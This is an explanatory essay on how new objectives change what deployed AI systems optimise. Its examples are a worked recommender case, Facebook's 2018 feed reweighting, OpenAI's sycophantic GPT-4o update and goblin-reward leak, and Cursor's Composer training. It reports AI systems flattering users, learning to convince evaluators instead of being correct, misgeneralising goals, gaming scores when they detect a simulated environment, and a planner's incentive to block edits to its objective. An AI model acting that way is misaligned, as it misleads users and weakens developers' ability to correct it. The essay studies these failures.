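# New objectives for AI systems after deployment, and how they shift what a system optimises over its lifetime

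## What it means to give a deployed system a new objective

Developers choose an objective for an AI system before they release it, and they often change it afterwards. For example, a social network might change the weights in the formula that ranks its news feed, or a company might retrain its chatbot on users' ratings. Often the program that does the optimising stays the same and still tries to make some total as large as possible, but what counts towards that total changes. The system may then behave very differently, and the tests it passed before release may no longer be good evidence of what it will do.

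Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. For example, a program that recommends articles might receive information about a reader, show an article, and get a score at each step. The reward function assigns the score, and the policy determines which action the program takes in each situation. During training, an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the scores, usually by changing the numerical parameters of a neural network. Deployment begins when real readers use the trained program. The objective is the quantity that engineers use to score behaviour in training, or that a planning system uses to score its possible courses of action.

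In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. The model is older than machine learning and is also used in other fields. Control theorists minimise cost functions, for example, and economists maximise welfare. Russell considers the model a mistake for machines at work in the real world, because people are very unlikely to write down their objectives completely and correctly. If he is right, developers will keep finding reasons to revise objectives after release.

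### Lifetime net utility

Suppose a system runs for T steps, which may be seconds, conversations or days. Write b_t for the benefits it brings about in step t and c_t for the costs. Its lifetime net utility is

J = Σ (b_t − c_t), summed over t = 1, 2, …, T.

The phrase is a description rather than a technical term, but the idea behind it is ordinary. Reinforcement learning researchers call a sum of rewards over time the return, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the field's usual goal as finding the policy with the largest expected return, which is the return averaged over chance outcomes. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general learning agents, refers to reward accumulated over the agent's lifetime. Rewards are numbers chosen by the designers, while b_t and c_t stand for real goods and harms, so the two agree only if the reward function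 measures those goods and harms correctly.

When a system has no fixed end date the sum can grow without limit, so designers usually shrink later terms by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

J_γ = Σ γ^(t−1) (b_t − c_t).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a benefit 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same benefit now. The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which can be used as a rough horizon, in this case 100 steps. It is rough because the first 100 steps carry only about 63% of the total weight, and it takes about 300 to carry 95%. Interpreting γ also requires knowing the length of a step. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) gives a horizon of 100 trading days for daily decisions at γ = 0.99 and 20 weeks for weekly decisions at γ = 0.95, which are the same horizon because a week has five trading days.

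### What the sum leaves open

The formula does not specify whose benefits count towards b_t. Russell points out that a medical recommendation involves the preferences of patients, families, doctors, insurers and hospital systems, and that a machine does not know these preferences at the start. Even if the machine knew each person's interests perfectly, somebody would have to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Companies also have to choose whose benefits to count. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise its models' responses for the benefit of users, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. A company that chose to optimise for revenue or time on the site instead could use the same formula.

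The choice of which downsides to count matters at least as much. A developer can easily include the electricity bill, but a reader's lost sleep is harder to measure, and any downside left out of the objective has a weight of zero. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes how strong optimisation can give up arbitrarily large amounts of whatever the objective omits for arbitrarily small gains in what it includes. A seemingly small omission can therefore have large effects as the optimiser improves.

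The sum also depends on whose lifetime it covers. This could be the life of one version of a model, perhaps a few months, or of a product that goes through many versions. If the sum stops when engineers retire a version, it leaves out any benefit from that version's work to prepare for its successor. The sum could also cover the user's lifetime, but users change. Russell asks whether the machine should try to help the human of 2022, the human of 2035, or some average over time. He also raises the possibility that a machine might gradually change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. J would then rise, but it is far from clear that anyone would be better off.

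Someone also has to choose the horizon T. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical model of a fully general agent, treats this choice as its "only significant arbitrariness". Discounting replaces it with an arbitrary choice of the discount factor γ. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* observes that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking a fixed distance ahead at each step can also make a system postpone its reward for ever. If its best plan is always to save until the last day in view and then spend, and the window moves forward one day every day, it will never spend. The developer, or whoever instructs the developer, has to make these choices before any optimisation starts.

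### The same form with new content

The form of an objective is its mathematical structure, such as "maximise this sum over time". Its content is the terms and weights in that structure. The content can change completely while the form stays the same.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a general design for systems whose objectives can change after deployment. They expect agents to learn from a continuous stream of experience over months or years, and to accept steps with no immediate benefit for the sake of long-term success. The reward function could be a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and returns a single number. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for a user who wants to learn Spanish. The agent maximises the number in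 both cases, so knowing that a system still maximises long-term reward is not evidence that it still does what it did last month.

For example, a recommender might run for 100 days and choose between two behaviours. Behaviour A shows each reader whatever will please them most that day, which gives a net benefit of 4 and an average of 0.2 return visits a day. Behaviour B favours longer pieces in series, which gives a net benefit of 3 and an average of 1 return visit a day. The original objective counts only net benefit, so A scores 400, B scores 300, and the optimiser selects A.

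Now the developers add a term worth 2 for every return visit. A scores 4 + 2 × 0.2 = 4.4 a day, or 440 over 100 days. B scores 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 a day, or 500, so the optimiser selects B. With a general weight w on return visits, A scores 100(4 + 0.2w) and B scores 100(3 + w). The two scores are equal when 0.8w = 1, so the optimiser switches from A to B once w exceeds 1.25.

| Weight on a return visit | Score of A | Score of B | Selected behaviour |
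|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 300 | A |
| 1 | 420 | 400 | A |
| 1.25 | 425 | 425 | tie |
| 2 | 440 | 500 | B |

The optimiser's code is the same in every row. For each behaviour, it multiplies the daily quantities by their weights, adds up the results over 100 days, and returns the behaviour with the largest total. It reads the weights from a separate list, so an engineer who inspected only the code would not see the change.

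The size of an edit to the weights is a poor guide to its effect. Raising the weight from 0 to 1.24 changes nothing that readers see, while raising it from 1.24 to 1.26 changes everything they see. The jump would remain even if the system could use A on some days and B on others, because the total is a linear function of the mixture and has its maximum at one end or the other.

B still yields 300 by the original measure, 100 less than A, so the rise from 400 to 500 is not a gain in those terms. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether a return visit is really worth 2 to someone whose interests should count. It may be if readers come back because the series are good, but if they come back out of a habit they would rather break, the developers have counted a harm as a benefit.

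The timing of the change matters too. If the developers add the term after day 40, the system has already produced 160 under A, and no later choice can change that, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Over the remaining 60 days, B scores 300 and A scores 264 with the new term included, so the system switches to B. By the original measure, its lifetime total is then 160 + 180 = 340. Neither objective would have produced this sequence of choices if it had applied from the first day to the last. A planner that could foresee the edit and block it would score 60 points higher on its original objective. This incentive is the source of goal preservation, a problem that comes up again with the Gödel machine.

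### Four ways to change what a system pursues

Developers can give a deployed system a new objective most directly by editing the terms and weights of its current one. They can also lengthen its time horizon, give it new instructions, or train it on new data, and each of these acts on a different part of the system.

A longer horizon can change behaviour even if every weight stays the same. Suppose the score again excludes return visits, and a new behaviour, C, spends 50 days learning what each reader likes, at a net benefit of 1 a day, then yields 8 a day. A scores higher than C over 50 days (200 to 50), but C scores higher over 100 days (450 to 400), and over any horizon of 88 days or more. Discounting can put A ahead again. With γ = 0.99, A is worth about 254 over the same 100 days and C about 231.

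Lengthening an agent's horizon can change its choice and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) works through two small cases, and this reversal happens only in the second. In the first, a longer horizon makes the agent more patient. It can take 10 at once or head for a distant jackpot worth 200γ⁴ at the moment of choice, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.4 the jackpot is worth 5.12 and the agent takes the 10. At γ = 0.5 it is worth 12.5 and the agent goes for the jackpot. In the second case, the left branch pays 10, while the right branch pays nothing, then 50, then minus 50, for a value of 50γ − 50γ². The agent goes right only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. With a very short horizon it goes left because the 50 barely counts, and with a very long one it goes left because the loss counts almost in full. Someone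 who tested the agent at two settings and found the same behaviour at both could miss the different behaviour in between.

However, a change in the discount factor γ does not always reflect a new view of what matters. In a grid world where an agent had to gather 40 rewards, Samiei and colleagues found that the best setting of γ moved from a horizon of about 16 steps to one of about 32 as they scattered the rewards more widely. They measured success by counting the rewards collected. The discount factor was a tool for learning, and changing it helped the agent pursue the same goal in different surroundings.

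New instructions change a deployed system's task without changing the scoring formula or the model's parameters. This works because developers have already trained the model to follow instructions. OpenAI describes a chain of command for its models, in which instructions come from OpenAI, from developers who build on the model and from users, and those with higher authority prevail in a conflict. The company adds that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that it does not want the models to pursue that goal autonomously. A model can also misunderstand a text instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists this among the ways an assistant can come to pursue the wrong objective, and gives the example of a user who asks it to "clean up my desktop" and finds that it has deleted things.

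New training data can change what a model is trained to do even when the training formula stays the same. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formulas for the main stages in which developers train large language models. In supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on pairs of a request and a good response, the algorithm minimises the average of −log P(response given request), so it makes the sample responses more probable. With different pairs, the same formula makes different responses more probable. Direct preference optimisation uses triples of a prompt, a preferred response and a less preferred one. Swapping the two responses in every triple would train the opposite preference without changing the formula. Training on new data can also cause what Chen and colleagues describe as catastrophic forgetting, a sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks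 after training on later ones, so a system can lose some of its old competence when its developers meant only to add something.

Retraining a system on new data does not always give it a new objective. A fraud detector loses accuracy as fraudsters change their methods, and its owners retrain it on recent cases to restore its performance at the same job. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, stress that initial training and retraining both update parameters but differ in their purpose and data. Their taxonomy of 48 techniques therefore records separately what changes in a system, why someone changes it, and how long the change lasts. An instruction may last for a single request, or for as long as a company keeps it in a product's standing configuration. A change to the parameters lasts until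 further training or a new version replaces it. Some systems also keep learning after release, in stored text or in their parameters, at several levels that affect how to test them.

### The training objective and the learned goal

The optimiser in the 100-day example reads its objective and selects the behaviour with the highest score. Training uses the objective to shape a neural network's policy, but the trained policy generally doesn't need a copy of the objective to act. The system's learned goal is what it actually tends to pursue, and this can differ from the objective it was trained on.

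The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a demonstration in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Getting the coin and going to that place had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the rewards could not favour one goal over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this failure, which it calls goal misgeneralisation. Roughly, the agent does well by the training objective in the training situations, but in new ones it uses its capabilities to pursue some other goal. An agent that bumped into walls after the coin was moved would not fit the definition, because it would have lost the ability to navigate, which this agent kept.

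Maier and colleagues call the opposite belief, that training yields a model which satisfies the objective, the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. They write the general training problem as minimising E + λΩ, where E measures error on the available experience, Ω is a penalty that favours simpler or more robust solutions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They identify three gaps between the trained model and the best conceivable one. The network may be unable to represent the best solution (approximation error). The training data are a finite and often skewed sample of the world (estimation error). The algorithm stops before it finds the best fit to that sample (optimisation error). They treat each gap as zero or more. Strictly, optimisation error can be negative, since a model that fits its sample less closely sometimes does better on real cases, but the sum of the three gaps cannot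 be negative.

They conclude from this that a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its objective. This is correct but rather weak on its own, because a total error above zero may still be too small to matter. A classifier that gets one photograph in a thousand wrong has not acquired a rival goal. The estimation error is more worrying because it changes what training optimises. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that has learned to recognise insects in natural photographs but fails on unusual backgrounds because it associates foliage with insects. Far more rules fit any finite sample than fit the world, so success on the sample cannot show which rule the model has learned.

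Deployment can widen the gap, because a system in use may change the world that supplies its data. For example, a recommender changes its readers' habits, and its next round of training uses data that reflects those changes. The quantity being optimised then changes along with the system, even if nobody edits the weights.

The objective itself can also be at fault, when it is a poor stand-in for what the developers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which training on feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. A perfect optimiser would not have helped, because the feedback rewarded the wrong thing. In the coin example, the system learned the wrong goal even though the reward was right. A developer who finds a deployed system misbehaving needs to know which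 of these has happened, because rewriting the objective is a direct fix only for a fault in the objective.

When a system has learned the wrong goal, the more promising remedy is to change the situations it trains in. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that the problem lessens when training focuses on situations where the agent's score falls furthest below the best achievable. In these situations, pursuing the true goal tends to require different behaviour from pursuing its stand-in, as in levels where the coin is somewhere new. The method depends on such situations appearing in training. Nobody can ensure this for systems that handle the whole range of human requests, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways elsewhere.

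The arithmetic in the 100-day example therefore may not predict what a trained policy will do. For a planner that reads its weights directly, a weight of 2 on return visits produces behaviour B. For a trained policy, the same edit changes the scores in the next round of training, and what the policy learns from them depends on the data. If most readers who came back in those data had received a notification, the policy may learn to send notifications. Scores would rise as the developers expected until readers learned to ignore the messages.

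Silver and Sutton hope to correct such errors as they appear, using signs of human concern to adjust the reward function step by step before the damage grows, though they grant that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply, argues that this plan will not work, starting with specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective but misses the intention, and goal misgeneralisation. User feedback offers some protection against specification gaming if users notice it in time, but less against goal misgeneralisation. The feedback corrects the reward function, and the learned goal changes only as far as further training carries the correction into the policy. If the right and wrong goals lead to the same actions in everything that users rate, that training has nothing to correct.

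## Facebook's news feed: one ranking formula, new weights

In January 2018 Facebook changed the objective of its News Feed, which billions of people already used. The feed is a personalised stream of friends' posts and news stories, where users spend most of their time on the platform. Until then, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told his product teams to help people find relevant content. Fortune (2018) reported that the new goal was "more meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described a feed with more connection between people and less "consuming media in isolation".

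Zuckerberg said the change would improve users' wellbeing, citing research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people than interacting with others. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall. The company also had a less publicised motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed the documents, and Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues have since published many of them in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*.

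### How the feed scores a post

Arvind Narayanan pieced together the ranking formula from these documents and the company's own descriptions, in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. For each post that the feed could show to a given reader, a trained model predicts the probability of each kind of interaction, such as a like or a comment. The score is then

score = a × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ),

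where p₁ is the predicted probability of the first kind of interaction, w₁ is its weight, and a depends on how close the reader is to the person who posted. The feed shows posts roughly in order of score, with some adjustment for variety. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at Facebook set the weights by hand and can change them without altering the form of the objective.

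Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* gives the weights for the first half of 2018. A like was worth 1 point, and a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text was worth 5. A reply to an event invitation was worth 15, though Hagey and Horwitz put it at 30. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

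Staff had little more than a month to choose these numbers. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also examined experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many original posts people would later write. A comment's weight therefore partly reflected how well comments kept people posting, which may have little to do with how much comments benefit them. The survey gave only limited support for weighting by type of interaction, since people cared more about whom they interacted with. A company spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook tested three strengths of the new scale on a subset of users before launch.

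### Two posts under old and new weights

Suppose the feed can show a reader either a friend's photo of a repaired bicycle or another friend's link to an article attacking a politician. For the photo, the model predicts a 30% chance of a like, 4% of a "love" reaction, 1% of a plain reshare and 1% of a significant comment. For the article, it predicts an 8% chance of a like, 6% of an "angry" reaction, 3% of a plain reshare and 4% of a significant comment. Both posts come from close friends, so this example omits the closeness multiplier, which is the same for each.

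The reports on the documents give no weights from before 2018, so the old weights here are invented, with 1 for a like or any reaction and 2 for a reshare or comment. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

| Weights | Photo | Article | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (invented) | 38 | 28 | Photo |
| 2018 | 85 | 173 | Article |
| 2018, with angry cut to 1.5 | 85 | 152 | Article |
| 2018, with angry cut to 0 | 85 | 143 | Article |
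| 2018, with angry cut to 0 and plain reshares to 1.5 | 81.5 | 132.5 | Article |

The lower rows follow actual cuts by Facebook. It reduced the weight of the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it announced a cut to zero. According to a planning document that Metz quotes, staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". Facebook also lowered the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020.

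In the example, neither cut puts the photo back on top, because comments supply 120 of the article's 173 points. With both cuts in place, the weight of a comment would have to fall below 13 to restore the old order. Narayanan similarly notes that the real feed's weight for comments stayed high in 2020, so posts that provoked comments, as divisive posts reliably do, may have done even better after the cuts. He acknowledges that nobody outside the company can know whether this happened.

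The closeness multiplier did work in the intended direction. If the article had come from a stranger, its 2018 score would have been 173 × 0.3, or about 52, and the photo would have stayed first. But when a friend reshares a stranger's article, it enters the feed as a friend's post. This may help explain why Facebook's researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content so common among reshares.

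### How publishers and parties responded

The example keeps the posts fixed, but people writing posts on Facebook could see which ones did well and adjust. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was spreading while videos about news and articles about animals or self-care did poorly. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

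One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that it estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard related complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions towards what did well on the platform.

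These accounts are good evidence that publishers and parties believed the weights had changed, fairly good evidence that some of them acted on that belief, and weaker evidence of how much the change affected public debate. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, and a party that campaigns negatively has an interest in blaming the algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but the count starts with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could account for much of the rise.

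In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments below them were more negative. The researcher then looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This is only a correlation, but the company's tests of a possible fix come closer to showing cause. When engineers reduced a part of the algorithm that boosted posts likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares, less false content spread on civic and health topics. Those tests concerned falsehood, however, and the parties' main complaint was about hostility. Independent support for that complaint comes from *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021), which found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents. A formula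 that rewards shares will tend to favour such posts, though the finding cannot show how much the 2018 weights added to the effect.

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage. The spokeswoman who answered Metz denied that the new metric was a "sea change", saying that the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. That is probably true, but new weights can change the ranking even when the inputs stay the same.

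### Wellbeing and the points that stood in for it

Zuckerberg said he wanted to strengthen relationships and improve wellbeing over the long term, but the feed optimised predicted interactions, which Facebook could count within hours. The two overlapped to some extent. According to one internal memo, users found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

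Wellbeing is hard to optimise partly because of how platforms test changes. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else, usually for a few weeks at most. Narayanan describes one long-running test at Facebook in which extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. A short test would have led Facebook to the wrong choice even by its own measure. Harm to a country's politics is even harder to detect, because it also affects users in the comparison group.

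Facebook accepted some short-term losses. At the end of January 2018, Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had cut time on the platform by roughly 5%, and Zuckerberg argued that the remaining time would be more valuable. But most of the later decisions in the documents were based on how much people used the product. In April 2018 staff found that the new metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September they had put more video back into the feed in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that the metric was no longer effective at increasing visits.

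By 2020 Facebook was also judging proposals to correct its interaction score by their effect on that score. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. She wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to a trial, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with the score. If the aim was wellbeing, a lower score should have counted against the proposal only to the extent that the score measured wellbeing, which was in doubt. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content. Backstrom said that, for sensitive topics, the downsides of engagement measures now outweighed the benefits.

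### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform could instead ask people which posts they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared this approach with engagement ranking on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. The users then rated the posts in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

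The engagement algorithm selected posts that were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings normally vary) and more hostile to political opponents by 0.24. Users said they wanted to see its selections slightly more than the chronological posts overall (0.06), but they wanted its political posts less (−0.18). Engagement was therefore a particularly poor guide to what users said they wanted for political posts.

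Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty posts by the user's own answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from showing fewer posts by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Stated preferences are therefore also a biased proxy, at least in this small pool of posts, about half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. The analysis was exploratory and covered feeds at only one moment, so it cannot show how writers would adapt to the new ranking, and such adaptation was the main problem at Facebook.

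*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a heavy weight on replies can cause problems. The study compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in posts. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the content of the accounts they followed, but −0.15 with what the algorithm amplified. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, a ratio close to Facebook's 30 to 1 for comments. The explanation is plausible, but the study was observational and its data on personal engagement came from 149 people.

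Changing the objective in a live feed has had modest effects so far. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months. Some alternatives promoted constructive posts or added reliable news, but none ranked by stated preference. Together, the alternatives reduced hostility between party supporters by 0.027 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a feed can be less divisive without losing a platform much attention. But users reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on wellbeing, which Zuckerberg had set out to improve. The researchers could alter feeds only on desktop computers, and could not test what would happen if every writer faced the new ranking.

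Going back to an old objective may not undo the effects of a newer one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm engaged more and moved towards conservative positions. Switching the algorithm off had no effect on political attitudes, according to the University of St.Gallen, the researchers' own institution. One possible reason is that ranking influences whom people follow, as Milli and colleagues point out. Someone who returns to the chronological feed still sees posts from accounts they started following while the algorithm was on.

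## ChatGPT and Cursor: training on users' reactions after release

Facebook's feed ranked posts that people had written, using weights its engineers put on predicted reactions. A chatbot company can also train its model on users' reactions, which changes what the model writes. OpenAI added a signal based on users' reactions to ChatGPT's training in April 2025, and withdrew the resulting model within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, began retraining its own programming model, Composer, on live use as often as every five hours.

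### A new reward signal for GPT-4o

OpenAI had run GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024 and had updated its personality several times. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes these updates. Engineers start with a base model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on a broad set of ideal responses. Then they use reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it.

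The simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum, as in the news feed's ranking formula. OpenAI did not disclose its formula, but said that the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes the model's behaviour.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI concluded that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

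Adding a new signal can reduce the influence of an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose a user says they plan to put their savings into a doubtful business. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on expected user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. The engineers give the ratings a weight of 0.6. They also give the model a memory of earlier conversations, which lets the flattering reply mention the user's past successes and raises its expected rating to 0.95.

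| Change | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| Ratings only | 1.04 | 0.98 | Candid |
| Both | 1.04 | 1.07 | Flattering |

Engineers who tested the memory alone would see no effect on the scores. If they tested the ratings alone, the candid reply would still score higher, but its lead would shrink from 0.30 to 0.06. The order reverses only when they combine the two. Training repeats the comparison over many prompts, so even a lead of 0.03 can change the model's behaviour a lot.

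These numbers are invented, and OpenAI was less sure about memory than the example suggests. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. The real update also included fresher data and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that retrained the model without one of the changes. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

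OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can rate a reply as soon as they have read it, but if the reply encouraged them to quit their job, the harm may come months later. In the notation for lifetime net utility, the rating captures some of the benefit b_t at the time of the conversation but misses any later cost c_t.

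### How the update passed its review

OpenAI's review began with offline tests, in which staff ran the new model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The results generally looked good, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users rather than bad encouragement given to well-meaning ones.

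Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, though OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. These tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the update had trained the model to get better ratings. To that extent, the test only confirmed that the training had worked and was poor evidence on whether the ratings were a good thing to train on.

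The company then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good metrics because testers were uneasy about it. It chose to launch, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI quickly reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours but, unlike the prompt change, removed what the training had taught.

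OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to its experts' impressions, and in some cases run an early trial with volunteers. These reforms change how the company decides whether to release a model, but its first statement also promised to change the objective itself by giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people come to regret, but it may do little for users who stay satisfied with a flattering model, and long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure.

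### A reward for being nerdy

The same statement promised users a choice of several default personalities. One of these, "Nerdy", later caused a different problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which first became clear in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to check for them. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52%.

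The numbers didn't look alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures rose again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explained some of this. To explain the rest, the investigators compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal for a nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

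Engineers had applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Mentions without those instructions still rose by nearly the same proportion during training, though from a much lower base. The same parameters produce the model's answers under every personality, so an adjustment for one can change the others. OpenAI also found that the model's own outputs, including some that mentioned goblins, had gone into the examples for later fine-tuning, which made the next model more likely to use the words.

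OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. So the company added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* quotes the instruction, which appeared twice in the prompt and forbade talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

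An out-of-place mention of a goblin does little harm, but this case is better evidence about cause than the GPT-4o case because OpenAI identified the specific signal and traced its effect through training. Developers who add a reward for one setting need to check its effects in others. Removing the reward does not undo a habit that later models have already learned from the data.

### Composer's five-hour loop

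Cursor's engineers trained on live use because of the limits of simulation. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, where the model works on a copy of a codebase and an automatic check scores the result. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out that a computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is much harder. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake and will try tricks there that raise its score.

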